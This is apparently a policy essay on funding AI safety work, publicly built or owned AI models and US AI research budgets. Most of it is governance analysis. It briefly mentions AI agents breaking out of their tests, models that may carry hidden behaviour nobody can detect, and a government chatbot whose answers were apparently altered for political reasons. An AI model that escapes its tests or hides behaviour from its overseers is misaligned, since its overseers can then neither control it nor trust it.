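*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible approach. It was published in August by the Institute for Progress, the think tank that Watney co-founded. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. The worry is that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people can make them safe.

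The government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and compute out of that research. They could instead go into making models safer, strengthening society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks, developing new applications, or widening the use of existing models. The authors do not think that current automation justifies such a shift, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

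The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, would write the guidelines with advice from companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover how to divide work between making models more capable and monitoring, controlling and aligning them, and how to move people and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. Each company would still choose most individual projects.

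This would be cheaper for a company than a halt, because it could keep selling its current models. But the company could respond by moving everything into sales and new applications, without doing any more safety research. It could also relabel risky research as safety research, particularly if it used AI to find better safety methods. Outsiders would need to know how the company used its compute, and the authors want companies to publish this voluntarily rather than by law. They also propose investing in technology to verify how data centres are used, but say that even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

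The proposal doesn't always make those who create the risk pay. It would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to sign research contracts with frontier companies, which could include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. Taxpayers would then be paying some of the world's most valuable companies to make their own products safer. That might still be good value if it produced research the companies would not otherwise do, but it is hard to reconcile with the polluter-pays principle.

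### Paying for research without controlling it

Critics reply that a company can't credibly judge its own products, however much it spends. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares the problem to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. AI assessors may face similar pressure if they depend on one company for work, own its shares or hope to be hired by it.

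This is a good objection to letting companies choose their assessors, but not to making them pay. Koivula and Tlaie want companies to contribute to a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select, pay and rotate the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10–50 million for a top company when they wrote. The four big technology firms planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and if all of it counted, the same rate would raise about $360 million. Companies would join voluntarily, though, so one that disliked the findings could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and the fund could support research as well as assessments.

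Outsiders would still need access to the models. One trial suggests that companies can provide some access without revealing their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an independent institute, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the setup kept the model's weights and AVERI's questions confidential. This is promising for safety tests, but interpretability researchers need deeper access than it provides. A levy could pay their salaries, but getting that access would probably require a licence condition or a contract.

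## The case for government-built AI models

If a government trained its own frontier model, researchers could study every part of it without asking a company for access. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should have the staff and computing power for public employees and independent researchers to build such models and test their safety. They add that if an AI system turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, officials in a classified facility should be the first to deal with it, because a company would have a commercial reason to release it too early.

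Most advocates have wider aims. They argue that companies neglect the problems of people who can't pay, that everyone needs access to AI at a fair price, that the public should have a say in how models are made, and that a public competitor would make companies behave better. A government could pursue any of these aims without training a model. It could pay for people to use existing models, supply missing data, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Advocates therefore have to explain why those cheaper options would not be enough.

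### Problems that do not pay

Companies build what they expect to sell. Suppose a health tool costs $50 million a year to run and would do $30 worth of good a year for each of 10 million people, who can afford only $1 a year each (all invented figures). The tool would do $300 million of good a year but bring in only $10 million, so no company would offer it.

Sitaraman and Pascal say that technology firms have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and adverts to show people, but have put far less effort into veterans' benefits or welfare programmes "because that's not where the money is". The Institute for Progress (IFP) says in *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) that markets alone may not pay for AI that investigates treatments nobody can patent, or that checks whether published studies hold up when repeated. Without intervention, IFP expects companies to build whatever is easiest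 and most profitable first.

Companies do follow revenue, but the argument also assumes that models built for paying customers do little for everyone else, which is much less certain. A drug for one disease usually doesn't help with another, whereas a model trained to assist well-paid lawyers can also explain a tenancy agreement to a tenant. The work companies neglect is often adapting a general model to the needs of a particular group, and a government could pay a company to do that.

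Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate this reply and point to defence contracting, where projects run late and over budget and the government keeps hiring the same few firms because it has little choice. These problems are a stronger reason to employ skilled technologists in government, and perhaps to have them build some applications, than to train a new general-purpose model. IFP shares the concern about the direction of AI, but it asks for datasets, prizes and long-term grants instead of a government chatbot.

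### Access at a fair price

The Public AI Network expects some AI capabilities to become so important for taking part in public life that everyone should have them free or at cost. One precedent it cites is the flat rate that the US government set in 1851 for sending a letter across the continent. The Network accepts that AI is cheap now, but doubts it will stay cheap once investors want their money back. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) cite ride-hailing as a warning in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*. Investors subsidised Uber and Lyft for a decade, which squeezed out competitors and left the two companies able to raise their prices.

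*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that good open-weight models, though free to download, don't remove the need for public ones, because they are useless to most people without the chips and engineers to run them. The paper compares open models to a library whose books are free but so numerous that nobody can find the right one without hiring a guide. Free services can also be withdrawn, as when Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ended the free version of its Qwen coding tool in April 2026.

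For now, though, competition is pushing prices down, as Anthropic's discounts in autumn 2026 showed. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, themselves say that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind the best. As long as these developers keep doing so, a government can widen access by running one of those models for the public. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility already does this on a small scale with computing power donated in several countries, and the models it serves include Switzerland's Apertus. Vouchers for people on low incomes would also widen access, but the money would go to AI companies.

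A government would need to train a model to provide access only if good open-weight models stopped appearing, or if none of them met an important need. Tan and colleagues support public money for training, but they object that it tends to cover only training. They want it to also cover data, later adjustments to the model and the cost of running it for the public.

### A say in data and design

Whoever builds a model has to choose what text it learns from, what feedback shapes its answers, and whose interests come first when it might do harm. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen want democratic institutions to make those choices. A public model could learn from out-of-copyright works, material the government has licensed, and data people have agreed to share. The people who rate its answers would work under public-sector employment rules, unlike the Kenyan gig workers who graded disturbing material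 for commercial models. Sanders and colleagues also cite Taiwan, where the digital minister, Audrey Tang, helped set up "alignment assemblies" in which citizens say how AI should behave.

The best reason for a government to train a model from scratch is that officials can adjust how an open-weight model behaves, but they can't change what it has already learned from and often can't find out what that was. Anyone can read the code of traditional open-source software and rebuild the program, but most open-weight models, as Tan and colleagues point out, come without the training data or the records of how the developer used it. Many of the decisions that affect safety also come before release.

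State ownership alone wouldn't give citizens a say, since a ministry can be as secretive as a company. The Public AI Network suggests oversight by a public regulator, or citizens' assemblies with real power over developers, who might then leave out features that the public considers harmful. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen accept that American politics can shift alarmingly, and they don't want a new administration to uproot the technology every four to eight years. But protecting a model from the next election also makes it harder for voters to change. None of these advocates has fully worked out how to keep a model stable between administrations while letting voters change it.

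A government could also pass a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and get permission to use it. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen concede that quick, strong regulation might make a public model less urgent, but in 2024 they did not expect Congress to provide it. Tan and colleagues argue more broadly that regulation can stop a company from doing harm but can't make it serve people it doesn't want to serve.

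### A public competitor

Like the public option in health insurance that it is based on, a public option for AI is meant to make companies match its price, quality and ethical practice. This works only if customers would switch to it. A free public model two years behind the frontier wouldn't put pressure on a company that sells coding agents to banks, because the banks want the best agent available. But it might hold down the price of simpler work, such as summarising letters or translating forms.

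Sanders and Schneier expect Apertus, which runs on renewable energy and respects copyright, to put a different kind of pressure on companies. Now that it exists, companies can no longer say that building a model this way is impossible. They may still say that their customers don't care, so a government that wants them to meet the same standards might have to require this in its own contracts.

Sitaraman and Pascal make a more practical version of the argument, in which the government is the customer. They argue that even if only officials could use the public model, companies would have to offer better terms, because an agency that disliked their bids could do the work itself. The agency would also have staff who could tell a good bid from a bad one.

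Their other concern is dependence on a supplier that may have its own views on foreign policy. Elon Musk has acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. An AI company could similarly withhold its models from the US government in a crisis, and the danger grows as armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for more of their work.

An agency can deal with much of this by running an open-weight model in its own data centre, where no supplier can switch it off. It would still depend on an outside developer for the next version, and the Pentagon would have good reason not to rely on a Chinese model. The security argument therefore supports publicly owned computing power and in-house experts first, and training a government model if no trusted developer is releasing one that is good enough.

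Sitaraman and Pascal also use the term "public AI" more broadly than most people, to include the kind of regulation that governments apply to railways and electricity companies. One such rule could stop a cloud provider from owning a model developer, and another could make it treat all customers alike. Either rule would put some discipline on the companies, even if the government didn't build a model.

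### Three public problems

Advocates say public AI could help with problems such as treating diseases, supporting languages with few speakers, and delivering welfare benefits. Companies already supply something useful in each case, but what they leave out differs.

#### A disease of poor countries

Antibiotic-resistant infections kill more than 1.2 million people a year worldwide, according to IFP. A company that develops a new treatment can expect to earn little from it where most of the patients are poor. AI models that could help already exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and other researchers have models that pick out promising antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that can kill bacteria.

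These peptide models are short of data. AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures in a shared database, while peptide researchers have only a few thousand tested sequences, scattered across poorly maintained collections. IFP wants the US government to spend $350 million over five years on a database of a million peptides. The four big technology firms spend that much on capital investment in a little over four hours. One automated setup can make and test 8,000 peptides every two weeks, so it could finish the million in just under five years.

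Any university or company could then train a model on the results. Someone would still have to pay for clinical trials and the medicine itself, because the patients would still be too poor to attract a drug company. A government-built language model would not supply the missing data or get the medicine to patients.

The Public AI Network has a different medical project in mind, a publicly funded "Doctor AI" that would give free medical advice in places with too few doctors. Access to data is part of the appeal here too, because the Network hopes a clear public purpose would persuade reluctant hospitals and clinics to share the records needed for training.

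#### A language with few speakers

Developers have concentrated on languages with plenty of text, especially English. Tan and colleagues say that Sweden's publicly supported model, GPT-SW3, began as a response to ChatGPT's poor Swedish. But Swedish has about 10 million speakers and many books and newspapers. A language with 20,000 speakers may have very little text online, and a government that trained a model from scratch for such a language would face the same shortage as a company.

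Building a model for a language that commercial products don't yet support first requires recordings, transcripts and translations, as well as speakers who can judge whether the model's answers are good. A government could pay for all of these and then adapt an existing multilingual model. If it also published the data, companies might well add the language to their own products at no further public expense. Tests also help, and Singapore's public AI programme helped develop one that compares models in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

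European governments have already tried building a separate model for each language. According to Tan and colleagues, these projects split the available public computing power so that none had enough to train a frontier model, and newer projects cover many languages at once.

One good reason for a public model here, even if a commercial one would perform as well, is that some communities may not want to give companies their recordings and stories. A public body could train a model under terms the speakers had agreed to, and could promise not to pass the data on.

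#### Help with benefit claims

A leading chatbot can already explain a benefit rule in plain language or draft an appeal. But it has no access to the claimant's file, its information may predate a rule change made last month, and nobody at the benefits office is accountable for its answers.

This is mostly a problem of delivery. The agency would have to give the tool the current rules, connect it to agency records, protect personal data and decide who is responsible when an answer is wrong. It would also need staff for people whose cases don't fit the usual categories. Sitaraman and Pascal mention benefits only as an example of neglect and don't describe a tool, but their advice on hiring is relevant. They blame failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act's health insurance website on the habit of contracting out technical work. Schneier and colleagues also want governments to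 recruit technologists, train existing civil servants and share what they learn between agencies.

An agency with such people could run an open-weight model on its own servers and keep claimants' details away from AI companies. Training its own model would add little, and shortening the form might do as much good.

### Who would build the model

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen propose a national agency called the Centers for AI Services, named after the body that administers public health insurance in the US. The agency would develop general-purpose models, and could hire contractors for part of the work. It would offer the models to everyone in the country at a reasonable price, perhaps with a basic chatbot, and leave specialised products to companies.

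The agency's designers suggested in 2024 that it should be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and an annual budget of $1.65 billion. This seemed generous because OpenAI then had fewer than 800 employees. The revenue and loss reported for OpenAI in July to September 2026 imply costs of about $1.6 billion a week. A public agency could be useful without matching that, but the designers' comparison with OpenAI no longer holds.

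A university consortium is easier to start, because the institutions and many of the researchers are already in place. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, describe New York's Empire AI. The state provides money, and scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions. The state put the computing centre in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, partly to spread the economic benefits beyond New York City. A consortium is better suited to research with no clear route to profit than to a public service such as a chatbot used by millions, because universities are not meant to keep a service running and updated for years.

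A consortium with its own machines is at least independent. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, by contrast, has relied mainly on donations from companies, including computing power from Amazon and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why Sitaraman and Parek class it as outsourcing. The donors could presumably stop giving, and researchers who rely on them may hesitate to criticise them.

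Other advocates want an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, where countries share equipment that few would build alone. This would avoid the European problem of many small projects competing for the same machines. Tan and colleagues also discuss an "Airbus for AI", in which national bodies organised as public utilities would work together, much as European countries did to make aircraft. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, already has some features of such a scheme. It has access to more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about 14 months. Countries that share costs must also agree on what data to use, which languages to favour and what the model should refuse to do. Agreeing on refusals may be especially hard for governments that disagree about free speech.

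IFP's "X-Labs" would be smaller and more specialised. The US government would give independent research institutions $10 million to $50 million a year each, with considerable freedom over how to spend it. A standard federal grant for biomedical research provides about $600,000 in total over three to five years, far too little to assemble a large dataset or train a large model. An X-Lab looks better suited to a problem like antibiotic resistance than a national agency whose main job is to run a chatbot.

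### Public ownership of existing companies

A government could also acquire a frontier model by taking over all or part of a company that has one. Senator Bernie Sanders put his plan for a 50% public stake into a bill on 18 June 2026. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over the shares as a one-time tax. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days.

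The shares would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list from Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One would be an expert on AI safety. The commissioners could use the fund's votes to block company decisions. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," Sen. Bernie Sanders says in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

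At June 2026 valuations, the fund would have been worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. The senator's office is only half right in saying that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the public would own half the equity, so it would bear half of any fall in value and the payments would shrink.

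The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). But the idea has some support beyond the senator's usual allies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, written by opponents, quotes President Trump as saying that some of his and the senator's economic ideas "aren't that far apart". Others on the left think the bill is too timid, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond half.

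Nathan Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but prefer a public option. They fear that a government that owned half of the AI companies, and grew richer as they did, would relax regulation and encourage people to use AI where it wasn't appropriate. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has not made the companies greener, and the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and have public institutions build a separate model.

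The bill would also do little for competition. A fund that owned half each of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would lose money if the companies cut prices to win customers from one another. The commissioners would have a duty to promote fair competition and a duty to keep the fund solvent, and the two could easily conflict.

In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders went further than the senator, proposing that the US turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies, but only if investors decided the companies would never make enough money and the companies collapsed. Congress would oversee research and product development, as it does at the national laboratories. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, charging users enough to maintain and expand them. This is consistent with their objection to the senator's bill, because an agency has no share price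 for the government to protect.

The condition was far from met in November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each seeking valuations of more than $1 trillion. If it were met, nationalisation would save the government years of catching up, since it would start with frontier models and the teams that made them. But Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. They also say a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The government could end up with models that were soon out of date and too few people who knew how to replace them.

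## The case against government-built AI models

The economist Jeremy Nighohossian wrote in the Washington Examiner in June 2026 that a government AI model "would be obsolete before it was finished". Nighohossian works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that governments are good at jobs with fixed rules, such as sending out Social Security checks, but bad at making commercial products quickly. He thinks governments should use AI but not develop their own, just as they shouldn't build their own mobile phones.

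Glenn Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He worked in US government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, and his essay is a line-by-line reply to Sitaraman and Pascal's paper. He admits he is not an expert in AI or policy, but he knows about large machines and the people who run them. He wants the government to work with industry, as the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already do on supercomputers, and he doesn't oppose public spending.

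Some objections of this kind apply to almost any public model, while others apply to a general-purpose frontier model but have little force against a smaller one built for a particular language or disease.

### Politics in the choice of sites and staff

A frontier model needs a very large data centre, and Nighohossian expects legislators to fight over which district gets it. He also expects them to add conditions that have little to do with AI, as he says they did with US subsidies for chip factories. A future administration might insist on union staff or American-made equipment, which could make the centre slower and more expensive to build than a private one.

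Europe's planned "gigafactories" give this worry some support. These data centres would each have about 100,000 advanced chips and be partly publicly funded. The European Commission received 77 informal proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. Each country can have at most one bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch called this national approach "completely stupid". The Brussels think tank CEPS would put the gigafactories where clean power is cheapest. Science|Business reports that CEPS worries the EU will share them out as a political compromise, though the Commission says it has not chosen any sites.

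A computing site's location affects its electricity bill more than it affects the model trained there. CEPS's *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) accepts spreading smaller "AI factories" across countries, partly because researchers can train models on a distant machine. A government can also leave hiring to an outside body. Lockwood's example is Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the Department of Energy. A model like Apertus, trained on existing public supercomputers, needs no new site, so this objection applies mainly to frontier projects.

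### Slow rules in a fast field

OpenAI's GPT-4 led an index of AI capabilities for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, as Pulse Z reported, and published the formal call for bids about 17 months later. If a government took that long to call for bids, the lead would change hands about ten times in the meantime at the recent rate.

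Lockwood thinks staffing is an even bigger problem. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public developer to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such people exist in AI. He says the government would have to pay some researchers more than it pays the president to compete with companies. He adds that good researchers would have to put up with decisions by consensus and colleagues who keep their jobs however badly they perform.

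Budget disputes could stop the work. Lockwood asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. The European Commission expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*. At that price, a gigafactory that lasts four years would waste roughly €3 million for each day it sat idle.

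Advocates reply that the government has managed difficult technical work before. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen say in their Brookings essay that the federal bureaucracy has a solid record with large teams of experts. A recent example is Direct File, a free service for filing US tax returns. FedScoop's *America needs a national model for solving big problems with AI* reports that nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025 and that nine in ten users of the pilot rated it excellent or above average. The Treasury then shut it down. Direct File is good evidence that officials can build a service people like, but tax software is much easier to build than a frontier model. Its closure suggests that a public model could work well and still not survive a change of government.

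A better reply is that a public model doesn't have to be among the most advanced to do simple work such as summarising letters. A commentary in Fortune (2025) points out that model weights go out of date within months, while chips, data pipelines and skilled workers last longer. Public money spent on data and staff would therefore keep some of its value after the first model became obsolete. The pace of the field is a strong objection to a government frontier model but a much weaker one to a modest model that the government updates once a year.

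The free-market objection concerns discovery as well as speed. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people discover which technical ideas work through competition, and that officials would replace this process with political choices. This is a good argument against nationalising the industry, but it is less persuasive against a single public model, because companies could still try something else.

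### Paying for what is already available

Lockwood says most of the money for public AI would go on duplicating data centres and models, not on solving public problems. Some of what a government would duplicate is free, including PyTorch, the open-source software that many developers use to train models. The Boston Consulting Group makes a similar case against national models and prefers vouchers for access to AI, which South Korea is testing, according to TechRadar.

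Governments are divided on whether to train their own models from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the US and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and four do both. Ukraine based its national model on Google's Gemma, an open-weight model, according to a contribution published by the Tony Blair Institute.

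#### What €600 million would buy

A government with €600 million to spend over four years would have only as much as the four big technology firms spend on capital projects in about eight and a half hours. The EU's biggest AI factory also cost €600 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*.

The Commission's estimate for a gigafactory works out to €40,000–50,000 per chip, including its share of the building. The other prices here are invented. Running an adapted open-weight model costs €3 per user per month, and a commercial subscription costs €20. Training a model and adapting one each require €200 million for staff, data and technical work.

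| Choice | How the government spends the €600 million | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | €400 million on a data centre, €200 million on staff, data and electricity | 8,000–10,000 chips, a tenth of a gigafactory or less |
| Adapt an open-weight model | €200 million on staff, data and changes to the model, €400 million on running it | A service for about 2.8 million people |
| Buy commercial access | All of it on subscriptions | A service for 625,000 people |

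The first option would pay for serious research. Nine thousand chips could supply the 10 million chip-hours allocated to OpenEuroLLM in about seven weeks, if the chips were similar. But *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on national AI models, puts the cost of developing a frontier model in the billions. The chips would also have to serve the public, and a chip can't do that while it is training the next version.

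Adapting a model serves more people than buying subscriptions because its main cost is fixed. With fewer than about 245,000 users, subscriptions would be cheaper, so a small agency should probably buy them. For all 2.8 million users, the subscription price would have to fall to about €4.50 a month each to match the cost of the adapted model. A contract that charged by use might bring the price that low, since many people would ask only a few questions. Subscribers would probably also get a better model.

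#### When the supply is cut off

The best reply to the duplication argument is that a government may lose access to the models it now buys or downloads. In June 2026 the Trump administration suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) uses this episode to argue against government ownership of AI companies. The episode also gives a government such as Japan's or Germany's a reason not to depend entirely on American models.

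*Against Comparative Advantage* argues that countries such as Germany and Japan may need models of their own, although its author served on the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a BritGPT would be poor value for taxpayers. US companies increasingly restrict who can use their most dangerous systems, and the US government can use access as a bargaining tool. Free models may not be a lasting alternative, because they cost a lot to develop and bring in little revenue. Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Chinese models may also contain hidden behaviour that nobody knows how to detect reliably. The author therefore proposes that state-backed laboratories build a fallback that improves on the best open models, while the country continues to seek access to the most advanced American ones.

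This is a good argument for keeping some ability to train models. It is a weaker reason to start immediately, because an open-weight model the government had already downloaded would keep basic services running while officials built a replacement. The argument also applies less to the US, where the main suppliers are domestic companies. A national model also wouldn't bring full independence, since the chips would usually still come from abroad. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) recommends widening a country's choices without giving up access to frontier models.

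Duplication is therefore a strong objection to any public model, large or small, that does roughly what an existing one does. It doesn't count against a model for a disease or language that companies have neglected, because there is nothing suitable to buy.

### Propaganda and surveillance

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. The next day it declined to discuss past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*.

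It is unclear whether officials ordered the change. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got answers while others got refusals. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* blamed the administration and reported that the chatbot had also stopped answering a question about Medicaid. On its first day, the chatbot had cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance. The New Republic also reported that it refused to answer a question about inflation, but The Straits Times found that it was still contradicting the president on that subject.

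America.gov runs at least partly on Google's Gemini, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. A government can therefore influence what its chatbot tells people without training a model. It can also pressure companies through its contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a proposed US contract clause containing "unbiased AI principles", which large technology companies have objected to.

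Training a model would still give officials more influence. Nighohossian notes that a public model might weight the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times differently depending on who is in power. Advocates want public control over these choices. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Schneier's website, says the government would "dictate" the design decisions in training. A bias from training could be harder to notice than a refusal, and it could spread to every product built on the model.

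People may also tell a chatbot about their debts, illnesses or immigration status. America.gov doesn't require an account, and its privacy policy says it does not keep messages. But the administration wants people to use it to enrol in Medicare and apply for passports, and plans to connect it to the government's login system. Engadget points out that the site doesn't explain how it will offer these services while keeping its privacy promises.

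Sitaraman and Pascal recognise these dangers and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. A government could base both on the rules for other public bodies that politicians might want to control.

#### Lessons from broadcasters, central banks and statistical offices

Public broadcasters such as the BBC have multi-year funding and charters that protect editors from ministers' instructions. Central bankers usually serve long fixed terms (14 years for governors of the US Federal Reserve), and many central banks have their own income and a published inflation target. Statistical offices publish their methods, announce release dates in advance and keep individuals' answers confidential.

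Rules on appointments and money would transfer well to a public AI agency, because people still choose the training data and approve each release. Its head could have a fixed term and a multi-year budget. But these protections can fail. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and Congress cancelled money it had already approved for public broadcasting. The dismissal matters for chatbots too, because America.gov relied on the Bureau's figures when it contradicted the president on inflation.

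A chatbot is harder for outsiders to check than a broadcaster. Everyone hears the same news bulletin, so a listener who complains can point to a recording. A chatbot's answers are private and may differ from one person to the next. An independent body could put the same politically sensitive questions to the model every day and publish the answers. Journalists and social media users did this informally with America.gov and noticed the change within a day.

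A central bank's inflation target would be the least useful example to follow. Anyone can compare inflation with a 2% target, but no single number shows whether an AI model is fair about immigration.

Statistical offices have the most useful practices for an AI agency to copy, although these would work less well for a trained model. The agency could announce changes in advance and publish its training data, its guidelines for the people who rate answers, and the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. But few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run, whereas a statistician with the right data can recalculate a figure using a published method. Reading the training data wouldn't tell outsiders exactly how the model would answer, so they would have to test the finished model. Confidentiality rules would need little change, because they apply to records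 of what people typed, which don't depend on how the developer trained the model.

Open weights would add a protection that none of these institutions has. Once outsiders have downloaded a model, a new minister can't change their copies, and anyone can compare them with the official chatbot. The minister could still change the official chatbot's instructions or filters overnight, which is much quicker than retraining it. If officials did alter America.gov between its first and second days, they probably changed its instructions or filters.

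Even with these protections, political control remains a serious objection to any public chatbot that millions of people use for information, including one that runs on a company's model. It is a weak objection to a model that predicts which peptides kill bacteria.

### Another competitor in the race

Lockwood thinks the government could not compete with the largest AI companies in training frontier models. People worried about safety may instead fear that it could, because another strong developer close behind would give each company more reason to shorten its tests and release its next model sooner.

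Some advocates themselves use the language of a race. Sitaraman and Pascal call for a "sprint" to build public AI, and *Build AI by the People, for the People* cites "the stakes of international competition". CEPS criticises the EU for copying technology companies' goal of artificial general intelligence, and would prefer smaller, more reliable systems.

How much a public model would intensify the AI race depends on how capable it is. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A Swiss or Canadian public model a year behind the frontier would give OpenAI little reason to hurry. A US government model at the frontier might well push OpenAI to move faster, and China could see it as a military project.

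A model behind the frontier could still add to the risk if its weights were open. *Against Comparative Advantage* expresses the hope that better public models would encourage American companies to release more advanced open ones. Those releases would widen access, but they would also give people dangerous capabilities that nobody could later take away.

Advocates can reply that a public laboratory has no shareholders to satisfy, so it could promise to stop at a certain level of capability and spend its remaining compute on safety research. As long as chips are scarce, every chip the government buys is one a company can't use, so total training might not rise much at first.

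Governments have their own reasons to race to develop AI, including military ones, and one administration's promise to slow down doesn't bind the next. President Trump has dismissed warnings about uncontrollable AI as a conspiracy to hold back American growth and competition with China, according to The Straits Times. A laboratory under his control would probably not slow down voluntarily.

A government frontier laboratory could make the state a worse regulator, as could the 50% stake that Senator Sanders proposes. If safety required a limit on training, the government would have to impose it on its own laboratory as well as on the companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) calls the entanglement of government and industry the most imminent source of risk in AI, which seems exaggerated after a summer in which companies' own agents broke out of their tests.

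## What governments spend now and what has been proposed

The US government publishes its total spending on AI research every year, but it doesn't separate safety research from the rest. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, puts the government's investment in non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. This is the figure people usually quote, and it comes to about $10 per US resident. The research ranges from machine vision to new kinds of chips, and only a small part of the money is for safety.

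### American research on AI in general

The $3.3 billion seems to be what agencies requested. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a request of $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025, compared with the $2,977.5 million Congress provided the year before. The total is also based on a broad definition of AI funding. About $1.95 billion was for programmes mainly about AI, and the other $1.36 billion was for AI work within programmes on subjects such as robots and data analysis.

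The newest official total is $2.8 billion, requested for fiscal 2026. It comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, more than halfway through that fiscal year. The total is modestly lower than the previous one, but it includes the Pentagon's research, which the previous one mostly left out. The document lists at least $636 million in Pentagon money. Without it, the request was at most about $2.2 billion, a third less than the year before.

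Congress rejected most of the cuts. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the deal would cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) 2026 budget by nearly 4%, compared with the roughly 57% the White House wanted. The NSF is the largest civilian funder of research mainly about AI, so spending on that research in 2026 was probably closer to the 2025 level than to the White House's request. The National Science and Technology Council estimates 2025 spending on programmes mainly about AI at $2.36 billion, including $754 million from the Pentagon.

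For fiscal 2027, the White House has again asked for a deep cut to the NSF, this time of nearly 55%. The House of Representatives' version would cut it by 20%, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. Congress had not passed any regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

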